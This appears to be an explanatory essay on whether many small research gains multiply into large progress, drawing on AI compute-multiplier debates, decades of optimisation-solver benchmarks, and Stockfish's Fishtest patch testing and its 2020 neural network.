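# How many small research improvements multiply into large AI progress

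## How separate gains multiply, and when they do not

A large language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict what comes next in a passage. Its developers can improve it by training it with more computing power (called compute and measured in arithmetic operations), changing the design of the network, choosing better text, or making the same calculation run faster on the same chips. A few of these changes have been large. The Transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017, replaced the older LSTM design in nearly all language models within a few years. Most changes are far smaller, such as a different way of rescaling the numbers inside the network, a cleaner set of documents, a fixed bug, or a faster routine for one step of the calculation.

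Many small changes can produce a large gain because their effects may multiply. A change that makes training 1.2 times as efficient lets a developer reach the same result with five-sixths of the compute. A second, unrelated change of the same size reduces the compute to five-sixths of that. After thirteen such changes, the developer needs less than a tenth of the original compute, a saving that people usually credit to a breakthrough. The argument fails if the changes are in fact related, if they stop working as the model grows, or if the researchers who measured them overestimated their effects.

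### Who holds the thesis, and who doubts it

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) that every frontier company regularly discovers "compute multipliers". He said these are frequently small (about 1.2x), sometimes medium-sized (about 2x) and occasionally very large (about 10x). With a 2x multiplier, a test score that used to cost $10 million costs $5 million. He cited a 2020 estimate by his former team that algorithmic progress was about 1.68x a year, and guessed that the pace had since risen to about 4x a year. At that pace, eight 1.2x gains multiplied together would supply about a year of progress, as would two 2x gains.

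Amodei used this arithmetic to argue that DeepSeek's V3 model was no breakthrough. If costs fall about 4x a year and V3 was about 2x behind the American models of a year earlier, then a training cost 8x below theirs would have been on trend. He excluded "shifting the paradigm", when developers begin to scale something new, as they did in 2024 with reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on long chains of reasoning. His figures are an insider's impression. He published no list of multipliers behind them, and he runs a competitor of DeepSeek.

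*Nature of progress in Deep Learning* credits AlexNet, the network that transformed image recognition in 2012, to "tens of thousands of smaller eureka moments" in chips, hard drives, image search and data labelling. *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* also describes incremental improvements, which compound across coding, data preparation, experiment tracking and compute management.

Some of the evidence cited for this view comes from OpenAI's *AI and Efficiency* (2020), which measured how much compute successive networks needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. Between 2012 and 2019 that amount fell 44-fold, in five steps of roughly 4.3x, 2.6x, 1.9x, 1.2x and 1.8x. *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement* treats this as normal for software, where a large total gain can build up without any revolutionary step. However, the steps multiply to 44 by construction, because OpenAI measured every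 network against the same 2012 baseline. They do not establish that gains measured separately would combine as well. OpenAI also found that in translation, the Transformer needed 61x less compute to match a system from three years earlier, mostly because of a single design change. Its advantage over GNMT, a newer and stronger system, was 9x, so the size of a change depends on what it replaces.

The most direct objection to Amodei comes from Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Byrnes, who says he has never trained a language model, describes two views. One is that people who set out to do something in machine learning very quickly come close to the best efficiency achievable with the data and hardware of the day. The other is that there is a very large stock of possible improvements, which would take thousands of person-years to find and would together raise efficiency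 by orders of magnitude. Byrnes leans toward the first view. He reads Amodei as claiming at least 3,000x over seven years, which he finds incredible. A commenter replied that Amodei had given 4x as the rate for the present only, and Amodei's wording supports the commenter. Byrnes's other objection, that some of the multipliers count hardware progress twice, is harder to dismiss.

### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

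Comparing the benefits of a cleaner dataset and a new network design requires a common unit. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) used training compute as that unit and called their measure the compute-equivalent gain. If a model with the improvement is trained with compute C, and the same model without it would need an estimated compute C′ to perform as well, the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C. A value of 5 means that the improvement raises performance on that test as much as five times the training compute would.

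One can also read the gain as a saving, with the new method matching the old performance on a fifth of the compute. The two readings agree only if the factor is the same at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) therefore defines the gain as a function of compute, f(C), such that the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. The improvement is scale-invariant if f is constant and scale-dependent if f changes with C. A single number describes a scale-dependent improvement at only one scale.

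The gain from a technique also depends on the test. Davidson and colleagues estimated the gain from InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI tuned on human instructions and preferences, at more than 3,900x for following instructions, more than 130x on some other language benchmarks, and nothing on many more. It would make no sense to multiply the 3,900x figure by another technique's gain on a mathematics test. Davidson and colleagues left open how much the techniques they surveyed would deliver in combination.

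Effective compute combines these gains with physical compute. In *The Least Understood Driver of AI* (2026), Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI defines it as training compute times the efficiency gain. Over a longer period, it is the compute used times all the gains since a reference date. A training run with 20 times the compute of its predecessor and methods 5 times as efficient has 100 times the effective compute. OpenAI compared this adjustment to correcting old prices for inflation, since a fixed amount of compute accomplished more in 2019 than in 2012. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that physical training compute grows about 4.5x a year, and that effective compute from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, grows over 10x a year. Dividing the second figure by the first gives a gain of at least 2.2x a year from better methods.

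This measure does not work for every improvement. Through distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a large one, a developer can reach an existing level of capability with very little compute. As Epoch AI points out, that does not mean that distillation at the largest scale would produce a better model than any that exists, so multiplying the compute of the biggest run by the distillation gain gives a meaningless figure. The measure also misses some work entirely. Patel and Han (2026) argue in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* that much research on model design made larger amounts of compute usable by stopping training runs from becoming unstable or running out of memory. Such a fix may make a large model possible even if it saves no compute on a small one.

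### The arithmetic of many small factors

If n gains g₁, g₂, …, gₙ multiply in full, the combined gain is their product, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms:

log(g₁ × g₂ × … × gₙ) = log g₁ + log g₂ + … + log gₙ

On a logarithmic scale, each improvement contributes a fixed amount, and the amounts add. In base 10, a tenfold gain counts as 1 and a 1.2x gain counts as 0.079. Since 1 divided by 0.079 is about 12.6, it takes thirteen gains of 1.2x to exceed a tenfold gain, and together they give 10.7x. Fifty gains of 1.05x give 11.5x. Adding the percentages would give only 3.6x and 3.5x respectively, so most of the effect comes from compounding.

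When there are only a few gains, multiplying them gives a modestly larger total than adding them. In an invented example, a team improves its data by a factor of 1.5, its optimiser (the rule that adjusts the model during training) by 1.3, its network design by 1.3, its learning-rate settings by 1.2 and its tokeniser (the component that cuts text into units) by 1.1. The combined gain is 3.3x, where addition would give 2.4x. An ordinary list of modest improvements like this one falls far short of a tenfold change, which is why the thesis depends on a few dozen of them.

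### A compute multiplier is not a capability multiplier

A model with ten times the effective compute is not ten times as good. The standard measure of a language model's error is its loss, which is lower when the model assigns a higher probability to the text that really follows. Part of the loss is irreducible, because no predictor can know exactly what a writer will put next. The rest shrinks as a power of compute:

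reducible loss = A × C^(−α)

where A is a constant and α says how steeply the error falls. Gundlach and colleagues measured an exponent of −0.093, that is, α = 0.093, for small modern Transformers. At that rate ten times the compute leaves 10^(−0.093), or about 81%, of the reducible loss, a cut of 19%. One gain of 1.2x cuts it by 1.7%. Halving it takes about 1,700 times the compute.

| Size of one gain | Number needed for 10x, if they multiply in full | Cut in reducible loss from one gain |
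|---|---|---|
| 1.05x | 48 | 0.45% |
| 1.1x | 25 | 0.9% |
| 1.2x | 13 | 1.7% |
| 1.5x | 6 | 3.7% |
| 2x | 4 | 6.2% |
| 10x | 1 | 19% |

Suppose a model has a total loss of 2.9, of which 1.9 is irreducible (the value Gundlach and colleagues use). A 1.2x gain lowers the total to 2.88, and a tenfold gain lowers it to 2.71.

How much such a drop in loss matters to a user varies by task. Amodei offers a made-up example in which a $1 million model solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. On that curve, a tenfold gain adds 20 percentage points and a 1.2x gain adds 1.6. He says another factor of ten may correspond to the difference between an undergraduate and a PhD student. A small change in loss can therefore accompany a large change in usefulness, but the compute multiplier alone is not enough to predict the change in usefulness.

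The same formula shows why small gains are hard to measure. Converting a difference in loss into a compute-equivalent gain requires raising the ratio of the reducible losses to the power 1/0.093, or about 10.8, so a 1% error in the reducible loss becomes an error of about 11% in the gain. To distinguish a 1.05x improvement from none, a researcher has to measure the reducible loss with an error well under half a percent, and two training runs that differ only in their random starting values may not agree that closely.

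### What full multiplication requires

Gains multiply exactly when each acts on a different factor of one product. Training time is such a product:

training time = operations required ÷ (chips × peak speed of a chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic speed that a run turns into useful work. If a better algorithm halves the operations and better engineering raises utilisation from 30% to 39%, a factor of 1.3, the run finishes 2.6 times as fast. OpenAI said in 2020 that hardware and algorithmic gains also multiply across the field as a whole. Only the saving in operations is a compute-equivalent gain in the strict sense, because utilisation changes how long the operations take and what they cost, not how many are needed. Amodei's compute multipliers are broader because they include running a model more efficiently on its hardware, and he says that new generations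 of hardware have the same effect.

Byrnes's charge of double counting applies here. Suppose a company runs its chips at 60% utilisation, then buys many more, and utilisation drops to 40% because the chips spend longer waiting for one another. Its engineers bring utilisation back to 60%, which is a real 1.5x gain. But a forecaster who counts all the new chips at 60% in the growth of compute, and then multiplies by 1.5 for better software, has counted that gain twice. Byrnes does not know whether Anthropic counts this way, but he infers that it does because he cannot otherwise reproduce Amodei's numbers.

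Even when gains affect separate factors, they multiply fully only if each one holds when other things change. In the example above, the new algorithm might suit the chips badly and lower utilisation from 30% to 25%, so that halving the operations yields 1.67x instead of 2x. Changes in scale are more worrying, because researchers find most improvements on small models, where experiments take less compute. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, treats whether such improvements carry over to larger models as a crux of the debate about very rapid AI progress. According to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who helped to train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many innovations that look good at small scale but not at large scale. Patel and Han suspect that some of the data improvements they measured on small models would matter less for large ones. Tests on small models can also underestimate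 a gain. Davidson and colleagues note that asking a model to reason step by step typically helps bigger models more.

Random errors in measured gains partly cancel when many gains are multiplied, but errors in the same direction accumulate. If each of fifty measured gains has an independent error of about 2%, the error in the product is only about 15%. A team that tests two hundred ideas and keeps the fifty with the best results will overestimate their combined gain, because some of those results were lucky. If every gain it keeps is measured at 1.05x but is really 1.03x, the team will expect a total of 11.5x and get 4.4x. Careful testing matters more to the thesis when the individual gains are smaller.

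### Overlap, Amdahl's law and ceilings

The simplest reason gains fail to multiply is that they overlap. Suppose two filters each remove useless documents making up a fifth of a training set's text, and the cost of training is proportional to the amount of text. Each filter alone gives a gain of 1.25x, and the product is 1.56x. If half of the text each filter removes is also removed by the other, the two together remove 30% of the text, and the real gain is 1.43x. If both remove exactly the same documents, the second filter adds nothing. Gains are called sub-multiplicative when their combined effect is smaller than the product of their separate effects.

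The retained share puts a figure on the loss. It is not a standard measure, but it makes unlike cases comparable:

retained share = log(measured combined gain) ÷ (log g₁ + log g₂ + … + log gₙ)

A retained share of 1 means the gains multiply in full. The partly overlapping filters have a retained share of 0.80, and the identical ones 0.5. Because the measure is based on logarithms, it can also be used to calculate how many more improvements a developer needs. At a retained share of 0.8, thirteen gains of 1.2x yield 6.7x, and a tenfold total requires sixteen. At 0.5, thirteen yield 3.3x, and a tenfold total requires twenty-six. These extrapolations assume the share stays the same as the list grows, which is optimistic if later changes would produce some of the same savings as earlier ones.

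Another failure comes from confusing the speed of a part with the speed of the whole. Amdahl's law, which takes its name from the computer architect Gene Amdahl, states the relation. If a part of a process takes a share p of the total time, and someone makes that part s times as fast, the whole process becomes faster by the factor

S = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

FlashAttention is a faster routine for attention, the step in which a Transformer relates the words of a passage to one another. A commenter on Byrnes's essay estimated that it makes attention about 3x faster, with much less to gain in the rest of the network. If attention takes 20% of the run time (an assumed figure), the whole run speeds up by 1.15x. Even if attention took no time at all, the run would speed up by only 1.25x. Software engineering has many speed-ups of single components by factors of hundreds or thousands, but these can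 therefore add almost nothing to the speed of the whole program. *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement* describes several large speed-ups, including a simulation that ran about a hundred times faster after its author rewrote it from Python into C. The whole job sped up by that factor because it consisted entirely of the slow code.

Amdahl's law does not reduce the combined effect of gains that researchers have measured on the whole run. In a process with two halves of equal length, doubling the speed of either half alone gives 1.33x overall, and the product of the two gains is 1.78x. Doubling both gives 2x, a retained share of 1.2. The first speed-up makes the remaining slow part a larger fraction of the total time, so the next one has a larger effect than it would have had alone. Speed-ups in separate parts of a program can therefore combine to more than their product, though this can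 continue only until little time is left to save.

Some factors have a hard ceiling. A run that starts at 40% utilisation can improve by 1.3x three times, reaching 88%, but a fourth gain would take it to an impossible 114%. Byrnes gives this kind of limit as his main reason for doubting that hardware-specific engineering can sustain exponential progress. He also cites quantisation, which stores a model's numbers in fewer bits and allows only four halvings from 16 bits to the minimum of one. He guesses that, on fixed hardware, such engineering might yield a 20x improvement over a hasty first version, and perhaps 3x over a version that already has many months of work in it. New chips make room for further gains, but engineers then repeat much of the same work, so the gains of successive years don't multiply.

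### Efficiency and the speed of research

The improvements discussed so far give a developer a better model for the same compute. Others don't make the model more efficient, but they help researchers find the next improvement sooner. For example, according to *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, modern methods of searching for good training settings often use an order of magnitude less compute than an exhaustive search. The final training run takes as much compute as before, but the team uses less to find the settings and can use the rest for other experiments.

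Efficiency gains and research speed-ups have to be calculated separately, because an efficiency gain raises the level of progress once, while a speed-up raises its rate. In a field that improves 4x a year, a one-off efficiency gain of 1.2x puts a developer 1.2x ahead, and that lead stays the same. If instead the developer's research runs 1.2 times as fast, and progress keeps pace with it, the annual factor becomes 4^1.2, or about 5.3x. The lead then reaches 1.2x after about eight months, 1.3x after a year and 2.3x after three years. Treating a 20% research speed-up as a 20% efficiency gain therefore overstates its effect over short periods and understates it over long ones.

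OpenAI observed in 2020 that when training takes less compute, researchers can run more experiments with the same time and money, so an efficiency gain also works somewhat like extra compute for research. It also noted that some new methods work across a wider range of settings, which saves developers a good deal of trial and error that isn't counted in the cost of the final run.

In Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (February 2026), Amodei estimated that AI coding models were giving "maybe" a 15–20% total speed-up, compared with about 5% six months earlier. These figures describe the pace of work, unlike the compute multipliers he discussed in 2025. He also named Amdahl's law as the obstacle to a faster acceleration. If we assume that writing code takes 40% of the time in a research project, tools that make coding ten times as fast speed up the project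 by 1.56x, because people still have to wait for training runs and decide what to try next.

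## Speed-ups in optimisation solvers since 1991

Airlines, power companies and factories use mixed-integer programming to make plans in which some decisions are yes or no, such as whether to open a warehouse. Programs called solvers find the best plan. Their developers have made them faster over decades through many separate changes, sold in numbered releases. Anyone with an old release can run it and a new one on the same computer to see how much the software alone has improved.

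### What a solver does

A mixed-integer program has the form

minimise cᵀx subject to Ax = b and l ≤ x ≤ u, where some or all of the xⱼ must be whole numbers

The vector x holds the decisions, c holds their costs, A and b define the constraints, and l and u are the lower and upper limits on each decision. Maximising a profit is the same problem with the signs of c reversed.

Suppose a workshop has ten hours of machine time and three orders to choose from. Order A takes six hours and earns $1,300, B takes five hours and earns $1,000, and C takes five hours and earns $900. The best schedule is B and C, for $1,900. This can be found by checking all eight combinations, but a hundred orders would have about 10³⁰ combinations.

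A solver begins by dropping the whole-number requirement, which leaves a linear program that is much easier to solve. The solution here is to accept A and four-fifths of B for $2,100. The workshop can't use this schedule, but it shows that no schedule can earn more than $2,100. The solver then branches, solving one linear program in which the workshop rejects B and another in which it accepts B. These give limits of $2,020 and about $2,083. Both exceed $1,900, so the solver must split each case again and continue until no remaining branch could beat the best whole-number schedule it has found.

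The other parts of the solver shorten this search. Presolve simplifies the model before the search begins, for example by deleting a twelve-hour order that could never fit. Cutting planes are extra constraints that rule out fractional answers but no whole-number ones. A and B together need eleven hours, so the solver can add a constraint that the workshop accepts at most one of them, and a similar one for A and C. With these two cuts, solving the linear program gives B and C without branching. The lecture slides *Presolve and Cutting Planes* (2009) describe both techniques as ways of tightening the model. Branching rules choose which decision to split on next, and heuristics look for good whole-number schedules early so that the solver can discard more branches. The speed of the linear-programming core matters because the solver uses it at every branch.

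### Twelve releases on identical machines

The best-known measurements come from Robert Bixby, who helped to create the commercial solver CPLEX and later its rival Gurobi. He describes them in *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (2012). In late 2007, he recompiled twelve CPLEX releases, from version 1.2 (1991) to version 11 (2007), for identical machines. He ran each release on 1,892 real models from companies and universities, with a limit of 30,000 seconds per model. For each pair of consecutive releases, he took the models that at least one of the two had solved and divided the older release's time by the newer one's, using the limit as the time for any release that reached it. He then took the geometric mean of the ratios, which is their average on a logarithmic scale.

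The eleven speed-up factors multiply to more than 29,000x. Version 2.1 was about 3.1 times as fast as 1.2. Version 3.0 was nearly 5.5 times as fast as 2.1 because the dual simplex algorithm (a method for solving linear programs) had matured. Version 6.0 brought little or nothing, while version 6.5, in 1998, brought the largest gain, more than 10x. On a logarithmic scale, version 6.5 accounts for a little over a fifth of the total, and the three largest steps together account for half. The other eight steps average about 1.9x each. Without version 6.5, the product would still be nearly 3,000x.

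The largest speed-up in the record came with CPLEX 6.5, which owed little to new discoveries. Researchers had been publishing work on cutting planes since the 1950s, and in the 1980s two groups modified commercial solvers to show that cuts and presolve could solve real problems that had seemed intractable. The companies nevertheless kept selling solvers built on the methods of the 1970s, and Bixby thinks the success of those solvers held the field back. For version 6.5, the CPLEX team set out to add as many of the published ideas as it could, so users got many older improvements at once.

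In the talk *1000X MIP Tricks*, Bixby (2012) broke CPLEX 6.5 down by component. He used 78 models that CPLEX could not solve before that version and could solve in under 1,000 seconds afterwards.

| Component | Speed-up | Share of the product on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting planes | 33.3x | 50% |
| Presolve | 7.7x | 29% |
| Choice of branching variable | 2.7x | 14% |
| Presolve repeated at each branch | 1.3x | 4% |
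| Heuristics | 1.1x | 1% |
| Probing during dives into the search tree | 1.1x | 1% |

Two of the six components supply about four-fifths of the total gain, but each component combines several techniques. *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (Bixby, 2015) lists eight or more families of cutting planes in the solvers of that generation and describes presolve as "numerous small ideas". How concentrated progress looks therefore depends on whether one counts releases, components or individual techniques. Bixby also chose the 78 models because they had become solvable with version 6.5, which biases the results towards that version.

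### Does the product match the measured total?

The six factors multiply to about 1,090x. Bixby gives no measured total for the 78 models, so the retained share can't be calculated. The product could be too high or too low. Researchers usually measure a component by ablation, which means switching it off and recording how much slower the solver becomes. If two presolve steps do the same work, switching off either one changes nothing, so both appear worthless. If neither works without the other and together they give 10x, each appears to be worth 10x and the product is 100x. Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, say that both happen in real solvers. One step may remove variables and so allow another to remove more, but when a developer switches a component off, the remaining ones often make up part of the loss.

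According to Koch and colleagues, Andrea Lodi compared CPLEX 1.2 directly with CPLEX 11.0 on 1,734 models and found a mean speed-up of 67.9x, whereas Bixby got over 29,000x by multiplying the speed-ups between successive releases. The logarithm of Lodi's figure is 41% of the logarithm of Bixby's.

The way the two figures treat unsolved models can produce this gap, which looks like severe overlap between improvements, even when there is no overlap. If every pair of releases used the same models and the same rule for time-outs, the product of the steps would equal the direct comparison, because the intermediate times cancel. But Bixby's set of models changes from pair to pair. In an invented example with two models and three releases, the first release solves neither model within 30,000 seconds, the second solves one of them in 300 seconds, and the third solves both in 300 seconds each. Only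 one model counts in the first pair, and the factor is 100x. In the second pair, one model shows no change and the other a gain of 100x, so the geometric mean is 10x. Multiplying the two factors gives 1,000x, although a direct comparison of the first and third releases gives 100x for each model.

The direct comparison can understate the speed-up because of the time limit. In Lodi's tests, CPLEX 1.2 solved only 15.0% of 1,852 models within the limit, against 67.1% for version 11.0. A model that the new release solves in 300 seconds can count for at most 100x, even if the old one would have needed a year. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) calls Bixby's estimate conservative for this reason, but does not account for the changing set of models, which can push the estimate up. It also points out that Bixby designed the benchmark while he was chief executive of Gurobi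 and had an incentive to show a lot of progress. Bixby himself calls his figure "projected", and it does not measure the speed-up that a typical user's model would have had between 1991 and 2007.

Bixby extended the chain with Gurobi, whose first release performed about as well as CPLEX 11 on public benchmarks. The gain he reported from Gurobi 1.0 to 5.0 also depends on when he measured it, falling from 16.2x in his 2012 talk to 12.8x in his 2015 slides and 9.3x in *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (Bixby, 2017). In the 2017 slides, he claims a total speed-up of over 1.3 million times since 1991, but that product has the same problems as the original chain.

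### From 2001 to 2020

Koch and colleagues avoided chaining by comparing only the start and end of a period. For each model, they ran whichever solver from around 2001 was fastest on it, and whichever from around 2020 was fastest, on the same modern computer. On the 105 mixed-integer models that both generations could solve within a day, the newer software was about 50 times as fast, equivalent to 22% a year. On pure linear programs, it was about nine times as fast.

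To estimate the hardware speed-up, they ran the same old code on an 870 MHz Pentium III and on the modern machine, which was about 20 times as fast. Multiplying this by the software speed-up gave a total of about 1,000x for mixed-integer programs and 180x for linear ones. On a logarithmic scale, software accounted for 57% of the mixed-integer speed-up and 42% of the linear one.

The 1,000x again comes from multiplying separate measurements, and the speed-up on an individual model can be far from it. Koch and colleagues ran nine examples with old software on the old machine and new software on the new one, and the speed-ups ranged from 33x to 43,725x. They also expect hardware and software gains to combine less well than they used to. Better algorithms mostly reduce the number of branches, while newer chips mostly add cores, which help by working on many branches at once. A model that the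 new software solves without branching gains nothing from a parallel search. Of 339 models, the old solvers solved two without branching and the new ones solved 25.

Refinement can greatly speed up the linear-programming core of a solver. Bixby describes a production-planning model with 1.6 million variables that took 29.8 days to solve with the 1988 version of CPLEX, 1.5 hours with the 1997 version and 59 seconds with the 2003 version. All three ran on the same computer and used the primal simplex algorithm, which George Dantzig invented in 1947, so refinements to the software made it about 43,500 times faster. After 2004, however, Bixby saw essentially no further improvement in the standard linear-programming algorithms. He found that difficult linear programs blocked about 2% of real mixed-integer models. Amdahl's law applies to those models, since better cuts and heuristics can't help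 a solver that hasn't finished its first linear program.

A more recent survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), puts the total speed-up since the early 2000s at three to six orders of magnitude, including hardware. It cites Koch and colleagues, so its lower figure does not independently confirm theirs. The survey attributes the gains to decades of incremental improvements across all components rather than to any single technique. It also reports growing use of graphics processors to solve linear programs. As far as Koch and colleagues knew, none of the leading solvers used them for this in 2020.

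### What the averages hide

The 50x leaves out most of the progress since 2001. Of the 240 models in the benchmark set of MIPLIB 2017, a public library of test problems, Koch and colleagues found 149 that none of the old solvers could finish within a day on a modern computer. The new solvers finished these in 104 seconds on average. An exact speed-up factor can't be calculated for these models because nobody knows how long the old solvers would have needed. If each failure counts as the old solver taking the full time limit, the speed-up for the whole benchmark set is 37x with a one-hour limit and 335x with a 24-hour limit. If each failure counts as a hundred times the 24-hour limit, the speed-up is 8,125x.

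Solvers have sped up much more on difficult models than on easy ones. Koch and colleagues cite a study by Tobias Achterberg and Roland Wunderling, who tested 2,928 models and found a mean speed-up of 4.71x for the CPLEX releases between 2002 and 2012. For models that were challenging for the 2002 release, it was as high as 78.6x. Even this understates the improvement, because the older release ran out of time on 732 models and the newer one on 87.

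Tuning may instead inflate the measured speed-ups. *MindOpt Adapter for CPLEX* (2023) notes that the MIPLIB 2017 benchmark is fixed and public, so developers can tune their solvers to it. Koch and colleagues say that developers did this a great deal and that progress may be overestimated as a result. Koch and colleagues also ran every solver with its default settings, which may favour newer solvers because their defaults are probably better tuned.

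A small average gain can also come from a huge gain on very few models. In *1000X MIP Tricks*, Bixby describes a technique that stops two branches from searching the same solutions. It affected 35 of 510 test models, and the median gain among those 35 was about 1%, but one model's solve time fell from more than 10,000 seconds to 0.01 seconds, a factor of a million. That speed-up alone would raise the geometric mean of all 510 by almost 3%. Another technique, which simplifies equations between whole numbers, affected fewer than 3% of models and cut one model's solve time from over 10,000 seconds to 0.05 seconds.

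Such gains multiply in the average, but no single user gets the combined benefit. Thirty techniques that each solve a different rare type of problem could more than double the average speed, while each user benefits from at most one of them. By contrast, thirty improvements to a single AI training run all lower the cost of the same AI model. Narrow gains are becoming more common in solvers. Koch and colleagues report that each new algorithmic idea helps a smaller subset of optimisation models than earlier ideas did, although every release still brings a significant overall improvement.

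## Small tested changes in the Stockfish chess engine

The solver measurements cover whole releases or large components. The volunteers who develop Stockfish, a free chess engine (a program that chooses moves), test almost every change separately and in public. In 2020 they replaced one of the engine's two main parts, so its record contains both many small gains and a large one.

### Search, evaluation and Elo

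Stockfish searches through possible moves and replies, and its evaluation scores each position the search reaches to estimate which side is ahead. The search saves time by dropping a move as soon as it finds one reply that makes the move worse than an alternative it has already examined. A better evaluation leads to better choices at the same search depth, and a more selective search looks further ahead in the same time.

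According to Stockfish's *Useful data*, a page of the project's own measurements, Stockfish 10 needs about 338 times as many positions as Stockfish 17 to reach a nominal depth of 49. Version 17 does not play 338 times as well, because it reaches that depth partly by skipping moves that version 10 examines. The developers therefore measure strength by playing games, and they express the result in Elo points, the rating scale that human tournaments use. In FIDE's *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations* (2025), the expected score of a player rated d points above the opponent is

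E = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts 1 and a draw ½. Rearranging gives E/(1 − E) = 10^(d/400), which is the ratio of the points the two players can expect to score. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Adding points multiplies odds, just as adding logarithms multiplies compute gains. A gain of 2 points multiplies the odds by only 1.012, but a hundred independent gains of that size add up to 200 points, or odds of about 3.2 to one.

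### One patch through Fishtest

Since early 2013, Stockfish developers have sent proposed changes, called patches, to a volunteer network named Fishtest. The Chessprogramming wiki lists 2,226 testers and 363 developers as of July 2024. According to Stockfish's documentation, a tester's computer downloads the current engine and the patched one, plays them against each other in the background and uploads the results.

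In May 2025, a developer proposed making one of the engine's penalties depend on search depth. Stockfish's *Creating my first test* requires such a patch to pass a test at 10 seconds per side plus 0.1 seconds per move, then another at 60 seconds plus 0.6. Each is a sequential probability ratio test, which has no fixed number of games. The server compares two hypotheses, in this case that the patch adds nothing and that it adds 2 points. As results arrive, it updates the log-likelihood ratio (LLR), the logarithm of how much more probable those results are under the second hypothesis than under the first. The patch passes if the LLR reaches 2.94 and fails if it falls to −2.94. Since 2.94 is the natural logarithm of 0.95/0.05, a patch that adds nothing has about a 5% chance of passing, and one that adds 2 points has about a 5% chance of failing.

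To a good approximation,

LLR = n × (b − a) × (m − (a + b)/2) ÷ 347²

where n is the number of games, a and b are the two hypothesised gains, and m is the measured gain. All three gains are in normalised Elo, which divides a gain by the variation in results from game to game. Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* explains the advantage of this unit: the expected length of a test doesn't depend on the opening positions or the share of draws.

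The forum thread *Stockfish* reproduces the results. The patched engine won 8,358 of the 31,648 short games, lost 8,050 and drew the rest, a gain of 3.4 ordinary points or 6.7 normalised points. The LLR reached 2.97, so the patch passed. The long test, with hypotheses of 0.5 and 2.5, took 177,720 games. The patched engine won only 604 more games than it lost, a gain of 1.2 ordinary points, but this was enough for an LLR of 2.95.

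After a patch passes both tests, its developer can submit it for review. Reviewers can still reject it, especially if it makes the code much more complicated for a small benefit.

### Why tiny gains cost so many games

A gain of 2 points raises the expected score from 50% to 50.29%. If the standard deviation of a single result is 0.4, the standard error after n games is 0.4/√n. For the gain to equal two standard errors,

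n = (2 × 0.4 ÷ 0.00288)² ≈ 77,000

The number of games needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gain. A 1-point gain needs about 309,000 games, while a 20-point gain needs fewer than 800.

Fishtest reduces the number of games needed by playing each opening twice, with the colours swapped, and counting the two games as one result. This cancels much of the luck from the opening. Judging by the published counts from the short test of the May 2025 patch, pairing reduced the effective standard deviation per game from 0.36 to 0.25, which halves the number of games required. Fishtest saves more games by stopping tests early. With hypotheses of 0 and 2 normalised points, a sequential test needs about 160,000 games on average to reject a patch with no effect, and fewer to reject a harmful one. A fixed-length test with the same error rates would need about 327,000 games for every patch.

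Such tests are practical because each chess game takes little computing time. Stockfish's *Fishtest faq* lists about half a minute for a short game and three minutes for a long one. At those rates, testing the May 2025 patch took roughly 380 days of a single processor core's time. By 2023, Fishtest could run tests on tens of thousands of cores, according to the announcement of Stockfish 16.

### Few patches survive

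Stockfish's developers tested nearly 13,000 changes for version 15, released in April 2022, and kept the best 200, about 1.5%, according to the release announcement. Volunteers' computers had played roughly a billion games in the year before the release, or about five million per accepted change. AI agents that look for improvements in model training now filter hundreds of trial changes in a similar way.

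Version 15 was 36 points stronger than version 14, an average of less than 0.2 points per accepted change. A patch that gained 2 points, as in the example above, would be unusually good. However, some accepted patches are not meant to add strength. Fishtest has a separate test for simplifications, which lets developers remove code if the engine plays about as well without it.

The project also runs regression tests, which are matches between the development version and an earlier release. Stockfish's developers warn that the gain in such a match is typically smaller than the sum of the estimates for the individual patches. One reason is that some patches pass their tests partly by luck, which the developers try to reduce by generally limiting an idea to four or five attempts. They also find that patches do better with the opening positions used to select them than with others. Both problems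 can cause a shortfall even when the patches don't overlap, so a shortfall is weak evidence that real gains fail to multiply.

### The neural network of 2020

Until 2020, Stockfish evaluated positions with a formula that experts wrote by hand from chess concepts and developers tuned through Fishtest. On August 6 that year, the developers added an efficiently updatable neural network (NNUE), a method from shogi (Japanese chess) programs. They trained the network on evaluations of millions of positions. Each move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so the engine can update part of the calculation instead of repeating all of it.

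Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* reports that the network beat the handwritten evaluation by 92.8 points in 60,000 short games, with an error of about 2 points. That margin equals about 46 gains of 2 points each. The network's lead over an untuned formula would have been larger, because years of patches had already improved the handwritten evaluation.

Engineering mattered to this large change too. When Stockfish's developers switched off the partial updating in a 2023 version, the engine examined 46% fewer positions per second and lost about 68 points.

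The same page of measurements includes a tournament in which versions 7 to 15 played one another at 5 seconds plus 0.05 seconds per move, from openings that favour one side. The table compares the tournament results with the gains announced at release, as listed in *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026).

| Version | Release | Elo above version 7 | Gain over previous version | Announced gain |
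|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Nov 2016 | 96 | 96 | None given |
| 9 | Feb 2018 | 142 | 47 | About 45 |
| 10 | Dec 2018 | 200 | 57 | About 50 |
| 11 | Jan 2020 | 231 | 32 | 50 |
| 12 (first with NNUE) | Sep 2020 | 406 | 174 | No Elo figure |
| 13 | Feb 2021 | 477 | 71 | At least 35 |
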